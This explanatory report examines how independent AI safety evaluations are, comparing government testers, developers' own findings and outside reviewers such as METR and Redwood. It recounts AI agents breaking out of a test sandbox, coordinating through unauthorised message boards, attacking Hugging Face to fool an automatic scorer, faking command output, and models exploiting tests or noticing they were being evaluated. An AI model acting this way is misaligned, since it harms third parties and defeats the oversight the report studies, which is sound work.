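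The successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May. The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website without explanation. In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as its source for both the instruction and the White House's part in removing the May announcement.

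The White House neither confirmed nor denied this in the article. A spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The need for secrecy doesn't explain the halt very well. There is a reasonable argument for it, because criminals could use a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers to choose which model to steal or misuse. But AISI went on publishing reports about the hacking abilities of American models, so the halt kept little from criminals, while depriving the public of a second opinion on AISI's results.

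The secrecy may also have been a win for one side in a dispute between officials. According to the same unnamed people, some in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI took CAISI's side and asked the government to give CAISI more resources. That support is ambiguous evidence of CAISI's quality, because OpenAI had seen it find serious flaws but may also have preferred a civilian body without powers to a security agency that could delay its products.

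Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director. In November, ABC News published an Associated Press article reporting that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article cited two former officials who knew of the conversations and withheld their names to protect current staff. They might be mistaken or resentful, and the article does not name the office. Reuters also reported that officials from the agency were to move to the White House. Anyone can see, without relying on anonymous sources, that CAISI has no permanent director and that the reports are missing.

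Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the arrangement replied that an agency closer to the president might gain prominence and money. They have a point, because CAISI had plenty of technical skill and very little influence. But no law defines the agency's job or protects its director, so it would keep any influence gained this way only as long as the president liked its findings.

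When asked about CAISSI, the White House responded with a statement about its new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. President Trump said in October that the force would report directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax. A tester who found a model alarmingly dangerous would be bringing that finding to a president who had publicly dismissed such warnings as false.

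### Testing Chinese models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI published its first such evaluation that autumn, covering three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models performed worse than the American models it tested, particularly in cybersecurity and programming. When testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

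Some developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, thought the evaluation unfair. Eric Hartford, an American who makes such models, called it politics dressed up as science and objected that CAISI had found no hidden backdoor or spyware. Safeguards are also hard to compare between an open model, to which users can add any filters they like, and a closed one, which comes with its maker's filters. And the choice of questions was one-sided, because a test for Chinese propaganda doesn't measure whether American models repeat their own government's claims.

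These objections are stronger against Lutnick's conclusion than against CAISI's measurements. A model that is easy to misuse is dangerous even if it contains no backdoor. Since DeepSeek's weights are public, sceptics can download the model and repeat many of the tests, which they can't do with an unreleased OpenAI model.

AISI's results provide another check. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. Britain also has close ties to the American companies, so AISI isn't neutral between the two countries, but it has no American export drive to support. Its figures support CAISI's finding that the Chinese models are behind, but weaken the claim that they are "far behind".

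That same month AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which they found less capable at cyberattacks than leading closed American models. AISI posted it on its website several weeks after CAISI had reportedly received the order to stop publishing. Perhaps the order didn't cover joint work, or AISI wasn't subject to it. One report isn't enough to show that the administration allows the publication of only the findings it likes. But an agency that publishes results on foreign models and withholds those on domestic ones could mislead readers even if everything it published were true.

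### Customer, promoter and opponent

A government that buys a model has a reason to hope it is safe. MeriTalk reported in July that the Commerce Department wanted one of its offices to help AI companies work directly with federal agencies. In Britain, the department that contains AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services. If AISI later found one of those models unsafe, its own department might have to explain why it had wanted to use the model in public services.

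Governments also promote their national industries. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a "race" for super intelligence that America intends to win and a programme to export American chips and models. A report that a leading American model deceives people would be awkward for the officials who promote it abroad. British ministers promote AI too. In its press release about AISI's tests, DSIT promised that AI would deliver growth and new jobs.

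A government can also have a stake in finding a company's product unsafe. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might endanger military systems. Anthropic had refused to relax its models' limits on use in autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the government six months to stop using Anthropic's tools. Tom's Hardware reports that a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still open in May.

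By September, government officials were contradicting each other about Anthropic. Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic", and two days later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the company was still a risk. This account comes from a blog post, *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), which attributes Lutnick's remark to Axios. If this account is right, the disagreement is useful to the public in the way Hume expected of rival institutions, because each side had a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In October, Trump named Michael one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

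This matters to CAISI's credibility even if nobody has ever altered a result. If CAISI announced that an Anthropic model was more dangerous than its rivals, Anthropic's supporters would suspect the Pentagon of interfering. If it found the model safe, Anthropic's opponents would suspect Lutnick. CAISI could answer both suspicions by publishing its methods and data, but it reportedly isn't allowed to.

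Some of a government's interests favor accurate findings, because a government that is a target of AI-assisted attacks needs accurate tests. In late November 2026, a large attack of this kind on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cut off benefit claimants from many of its online services for days, according to TRT Haber. But a secret report would meet the government's need, so being a target is a better reason to expect honest testing than honest publication.

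### The problem of approval

To uphold a complaint about an AI model, a government that cleared the model for release may have to criticize its own decision. The American government put itself in this position twice in the summer of 2026.

In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company took them offline. The government later let access resume. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and that CAISI's work had little effect on the outcome. Relying partly on other outlets' reporting, Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work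 with Anthropic on reopening access.

A critic who thinks officials should have kept GPT-5.6 off the market could cite AISI's simulations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised attack in 6.3% of runs. The officials could reasonably reply that AISI had switched off the filters that protect the public version. They might add that they had assessed how well the model could hack, which is a separate question from whether it was willing to disobey. But the public can't check what they assessed, because CAISI published no assessment of the model. The officials who approved the model would also have to judge whether approving it was a mistake.

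The same difficulty arises when a government has been too strict. Anthropic or its customers might say that the June restrictions were needless and cite their quick reversal as evidence. A defender of the restrictions could reply that Mythos 5 later took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July incident. Without the June test results, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials foresaw such behavior or were simply angry with Anthropic.

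Executive Order 14409, the order CAISI's silence was supposed to accommodate, would make such decisions routine. It creates a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive them. Taking part is voluntary, so this is not a licence. But if a trusted partner misused a model, the government would be judging a process it had designed and run.

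In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outsider with the right expertise can catch the agency's errors. She proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while security agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and skilled staff, and they don't depend on money from developers. However, several depend on the Pentagon, which has called Anthropic a risk.

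Transformer reports that members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth may conflict with safety. Moving it to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, would only replace a promoter's conflict of interest with an opponent's. A more modest bill would define CAISI's job in law and raise its yearly funding to $20 million. That would make it harder to sideline, though the White House might still choose its director. Another draft bill would have CAISI license the private auditors who check developers, which would give it a reason to defend its own approval whenever an auditor missed something.

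AISI avoids much of this problem because it doesn't approve models. When it reported that Astra attacked simulated targets, it had no earlier approval to retract. The European office doesn't license models before release either, but it may find it awkward to fine a company after reading its safety plan and raising no objection. If the tester is separate from whoever permits the release, at least one government body can still say the permission was a mistake.

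The officials who give permission could also write down their reasons that day, including what they did and didn't test and which result would have made them refuse. If the details were too dangerous to publish, they could file the document with a congressional committee or a court. They would still want to defend a bad decision after an accident, but they would have to defend it with the reasons they had at the time.

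## How do AI developers' own findings compare with outsiders' findings?

Government testers see only some models, usually after the developer has done most of its own testing. As Scripps News points out, most public information about the risks of AI has come from the companies that build it.

### How a company tests its own model

A developer usually begins with a safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The policy lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to precautions once a model reaches it. For example, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company might have to guard the model more closely and filter its answers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent models have crossed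 such thresholds and triggered stronger protections.

The company's staff test the model, often with its filters off. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure whether a model can write a working attack on a piece of software. Staff report the results in the system card, and management decides whether to release the model. The company also sets the threshold and can rewrite the policy.

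No outsider can study a model with as much access or speed as the company developing it. Employees can test a half-trained model, look up its training data, and ask the colleague who built it why it behaves oddly. If the answer concerns them, they can stop the training run within a day.

Tests of a model don't show whether staff report alarming results, whether the board hears about them or whether anyone can delay a launch. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking this at AI companies. They suggest internal audit, in which a department checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have such departments. An internal auditor could retest the models, but the results would soon be out of date because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. Checks on incident response or access to unreleased models stay valid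 for longer. Checks on who has the authority to stop a release stay valid longest and cost least.

Major models come out about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an annual audit would come three releases late. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but signatories can decide who does the assessment.

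An internal auditor is not independent, because the company appoints, pays and can dismiss her. Gomez and colleagues discuss adding outside specialists under an internal head of audit, which would add expertise and some independence. Even without the specialists, an internal auditor might get candid answers from colleagues, as Penney's committee did at Windscale, but the public might not see her report.

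### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They got both, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

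OpenAI then invited in two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. The page counts below come from a New York Times article in The Indian Express.

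| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Investigators | Staff, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records | Six days in OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
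| Outside the agreed scope | Not applicable | Safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's response and the causes in training |
| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't public |

OpenAI itself reported the most embarrassing facts about its staff. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server, and a team at the company noticed around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

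Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these missed warnings its headline. An internal auditor checking incident response might have asked in June who had the authority to stop a test. The outside investigators couldn't have reported this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its response. OpenAI's admissions deserve considerable weight, but they don't rule out something worse, just as a ministry's apology for a late inspection doesn't rule out a leak.

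OpenAI also had better evidence about causes. Its staff searched the records of millions of training and test runs. They found that models had sometimes been rewarded in training for breaking out of the limits of a task, and that this probing became more common over the course of one training run used to develop the research model. The outsiders could not run the research model, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too.

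### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues learned more about how the agents had behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Until then, people had thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group.

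Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but they nearly always carried on. The investigators found one that refused to take part. They also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

The investigators could easily have missed much of this. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected. By the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI later estimated held only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back for a third visit and gave them almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search. To check that little was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the point at which an agent had written each one, which they found for 93. OpenAI deserves credit for twice extending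 an investigation it could have ended after two days, but the outsiders got their best evidence only because OpenAI chose to extend it.

The two reports give different motives for the agents' attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's own investigation reached the same conclusion, according to The Decoder, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, while Wijk and colleagues had read some of their reasoning. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the agents' motives varied. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding answers or other agents' records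 was the main motive for about 30. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

A second disagreement is about whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had made a command appear to have produced output that it had not. All were small, obvious experiments. Perhaps OpenAI was referring to different logs, or to attempts during training. OpenAI was better placed to clear this up, because it had received the outsiders' final draft a week before publication, while they had not seen its report.

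OpenAI also called the attack an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of events. Its own data cast some doubt on this, because they show that improper information sharing between agents grew more serious during training. Several OpenAI researchers told the outsiders that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agreement left out some questions, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

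Still, the outsiders confirmed much of OpenAI's account. They agreed that the research model did most of the damage, attributing about 95% of the agents to it and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. They also agreed that impossible tasks had pushed the agents towards cheating. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Both found very little sign that agents were trying to deceive people rather than automatic checks. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because OpenAI supplied the outsiders' data and used their work in its own analysis.

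The outsiders' methods also had a weakness. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, to analyze it. Hjalmar Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysts were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, and Ryan Greenblatt jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators checked what they could and said they couldn't rule out that the model had deceived them. OpenAI's search covered far more records and also depended on automated review.

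Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the outsiders might not have covered the most important part. On 19 July, after the period they examined, agents broke much further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The public has only OpenAI's account of that episode.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build their successors. If this speeds up research, more capable models will arrive sooner and there will be less time to make each one safe. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", so the company must judge whether its own research has passed it.

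In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the newsletter thezvi. In November, METR published a figure of 1.9. The two numbers measure different things, so METR's higher figure does not show that Anthropic understated the speed-up.

The figure in the system card appears to be a minimum for how much AI speeds up research. METR measured how fast the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025, and divided that by how fast they had risen before. The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This figure covers acceleration from any cause, including ideas that researchers had without AI's help.

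METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. If "most" means anywhere from just over half to nearly all of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate. Anthropic's "at least 1.5" is consistent with almost all of that range.

Anthropic's card for a Haiku model may be a closer comparison. Thezvi says it gave an estimate of about 1.7 for the acceleration. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, so outsiders who could test only released models would have seen less of the acceleration. But both estimates rely on Anthropic's own version of the index and on scores that Anthropic supplied.

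METR had much more than the scores. Scripps News reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It also held about 15 interviews and saw staff surveys, records of computing power and internal documents about research done by AI. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR could confidently rule out one explanation, that Anthropic had been increasing its training compute faster than before. Its case that AI was the main cause is weaker because it rests partly on what employees said about their own productivity, which people often judge poorly.

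METR cautioned that the benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. It also noted that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Overall, METR judged that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just finding what it had predicted.

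Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and for the public version Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could say that Anthropic had made these cuts and that some of METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, though also a convenient one for a company with competitors.

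It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like rapid progress. Its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. A high figure would support his warning but also invite people to ask why Anthropic hadn't slowed down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described this report as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold.

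The evidence of a gap between Anthropic's public statements and outsiders' findings is better for its risk reports, which argue that the dangers from its models are low enough to accept. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. Anthropic had shown METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR later compared the public version of the August report with a private version and other internal data, which Anthropic had let it see, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

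McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI and examine how it monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but that they were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

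The outside reviewers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and on 22 October the public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In some earlier reviews, outsiders could say what kind of information a company had removed. Here they could not disclose redactions without permission, so a reader can't tell whether anything important is missing.

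OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products. METR and Redwood have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit, so their findings may describe a weaker system than the current one.

OpenAI's own report on Hugging Face had been more reassuring about its safeguards. In August the company said that the protections on its products would have detected the attack, and that preliminary experiments suggested an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This may well be true, and Wijk and colleagues, who had not been asked to test the claim, also thought it likely that the filters OpenAI had switched off would have blocked many of those actions. But the pilot had ended two weeks before OpenAI published its claims, and readers did not learn until eight weeks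 after publication that outsiders had found faults in the company's monitoring. Some delay was sensible, since publishing a weakness before fixing it helps attackers.

### Who knew first?

As Puerto Rico's revised death toll showed, an admission is weaker evidence of candour when outsiders already know most of the story.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

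One day is quick, but Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI could perhaps have delayed the news for a few weeks, but it would have been reckless to count on keeping it secret. OpenAI (2026) also gave its announcement a gentle headline, which said that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

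OpenAI's later disclosures are better evidence of candour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) records that OpenAI described the agents' message board on 5 August, before the outsiders had published anything. Three weeks later, OpenAI published the missed warnings from May and June, which Hugging Face could not have found in its own logs. The outside investigators knew about some of the activity in June, but they had agreed not to assess how OpenAI's staff responded to it.

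Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents with rogue agents that summer, according to the New York Times. Anthropic could not be certain that its models' break-ins would stay secret either, because any of the affected organisations might have noticed on its own. However, an organisation can't always tell from an intruder's traces who sent it.

The companies could more safely have hidden failures that had no outside victim. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including cases of agents faking results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had voluntarily given METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, objected that reporting is still voluntary,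 so he could not know whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented.

### What three invitations can show

In each comparison, the outsiders found something less flattering than the company's public account. This suggests that developers' findings may be too favourable, but three cases can't show how often. Companies decided whom to admit, which questions to allow and what to publish. A developer hiding something much worse would probably not have invited outsiders, so it would not appear in the comparison. On the other hand, OpenAI called in the Hugging Face investigators after an unusually bad failure, so that case is a poor guide to ordinary system cards.

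The outside reviewers also largely overlap, since METR took part in all three reviews and Redwood in two. If METR tends to see danger too readily, or to be too polite, all three comparisons will share the error. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their judgements while drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but some of the wording may still be milder than it would otherwise have been.

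The random rechecks in Gujarat suggest a better way to compare developers' findings with outsiders' findings. A developer could list every safety claim in a system card before release, then let outsiders randomly choose a fifth of them to retest, with whatever access each test required. Some claims would be too expensive to retest in full, and the company might still need to keep the details private. But after a dozen system cards, outsiders could report an error rate rather than three individual cases.

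## What makes an outside evaluator of AI companies independent?

METR is neither an AI developer nor part of a government, so its reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic count as independent external evaluations. But it depended on the companies to invite it and give it access. Because an evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, it helps to check each one separately.

An outside evaluator's independence depends on several factors, six of which are fairly easy to check: who selects the evaluator, who pays it, what access it gets and for how long, who may edit its report, who can end the arrangement, and where its staff worked before and may work next. The answers differ for METR, a commercial auditor and a state-licensed auditor.

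| | METR | Commercial auditor | State-licensed auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | The company invites it, and METR can decline | The client | Usually the client, from the state's list |
| Who pays? | Donors, though companies supply free access and computing credits | The client | Usually the client |
| What access, and for how long? | Whatever the company offers | Whatever the contract allows | The contract, unless the law sets a minimum |
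| Who may edit the report? | The company can remove confidential material | Depends on the contract | The state can limit the client's cuts |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The company, by not inviting METR again | The client | The client, and the state can also withdraw the licence |
| Where do staff come from and go? | Some come from AI companies | Often to and from clients' industries | The state can impose a waiting period |

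### METR's donors and its access

METR is funded by donations and charges the companies no fees, so it has no fees to lose by writing a critical report. It could probably raise the money to replace its free computing credits, but only OpenAI can give it access to an unreleased OpenAI model. An accountant who loses a client can look for another one, whereas METR would lose its only way to examine that company's internal models. The Hugging Face investigators' worry about future invitations is much like an accountant's worry about next year's contract.

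Donors can have interests too. If people give to METR because they fear AI, alarming results might bring in more money. METR's record offers some evidence against a strong bias toward such results. In 2025 it published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, which made AI look less powerful than many people had assumed.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, which raises the same doubt White House officials had about Collin Burns at CAISI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may also go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A complete ban on shareholders would be simpler, but it might leave too few people to do the work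 because so many of the field's experts own shares in AI companies.

### The client who comes back every year

It helps if a commercial auditor promises that its fee won't depend on the result, but the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring in next year's contract. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor would find these limits hard to meet. If one firm audited six leading AI companies for equal fees and had no other clients, each would supply almost 17% of its fees, so even a firm with the whole market would exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, and point out that a firm could reduce its dependence on each client by taking on other work.

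Limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client wouldn't have prevented the accounting failure at Enron. Brundage and colleagues use the energy company to illustrate what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. More than half of the money was for consulting rather than auditing. A ban on selling advice to audit clients, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, would have addressed that problem more directly than a revenue limit.

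The more thorough remedy is to stop the company from choosing and paying the auditor, as the researchers in Gujarat did alongside their random rechecks. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source only for their two most demanding kinds of audit. But they wanted the industry to make progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before it grew used to the present system.

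A state licence for auditors helps because it lets someone other than the client punish bad work. But a developer that can choose from twenty licensed auditors may still look for the most accommodating one. Standard terms for every audit would make this harder, because auditors could no longer agree to see or publish less.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can be fully independent and still see too little to reach a useful conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are their rough estimates.

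| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | What the audit may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with its filters on or off, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability of the kind tested | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
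| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | The company tested the model as it described and followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision | The company has disclosed all its major training runs, and its safety claims still hold | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
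| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is complying even if it would like to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses, but assume that nobody is deceiving them. Only the upper two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-4 might one day let the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement, and that governments would probably have to take part.

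Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An accurate audit of a flagship product can still give a wrong picture of the company, which may have a more dangerous model elsewhere. For example, the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so even an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it. An audit's findings can also become outdated if the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and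 colleagues suggest that audit certificates should lapse automatically after such changes.

### Access under the European code

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what an evaluator should get in each case.

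Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose an access level for each of these standards:

- AL1, for best practice, is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can question the model and read its answers, which may be enough for a minor update.
- AL2, for the state of the art, is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can also see some of what happens inside the model, which suits a release with much greater abilities.
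- AL3, for more innovative practice, is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can inspect everything inside the model and retrain it. This suits a very large jump in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

Deeper access can reveal dangers that questioning misses. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator may be able to see the probability that the model assigned to each next word, and so notice the danger without waiting for the answer to appear.

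Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluators have had more than 20 working days. In a few days, an evaluator can run prepared tests but can hardly design new ones to follow up on the first results.

An access level describes what evaluators receive, while an assurance level describes what they are entitled to conclude. An evaluator with AL3 access to a single model for two weeks would know a lot about that model but almost nothing about the company's other models. The two proposals fit together well, but Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both, so the fit is only weak evidence that either is right.

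### What OpenAI wants from its testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to explain exactly which claim a test supports and how they ruled out misleading results. A result may mislead because the model refused the task, saw the answers in training, did badly on purpose, or exploited a flaw in the test to get a good score.

Two evaluations of OpenAI models show why an outside evaluator needs to see more than a model's answers. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's staff removed successes that came from exploiting the tests. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might stop its release, to see whether the model would underperform. It still answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found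 signs that the model suspected its behaviour was being tested. This made the result less reassuring, and Apollo could not have known it from the answers alone.

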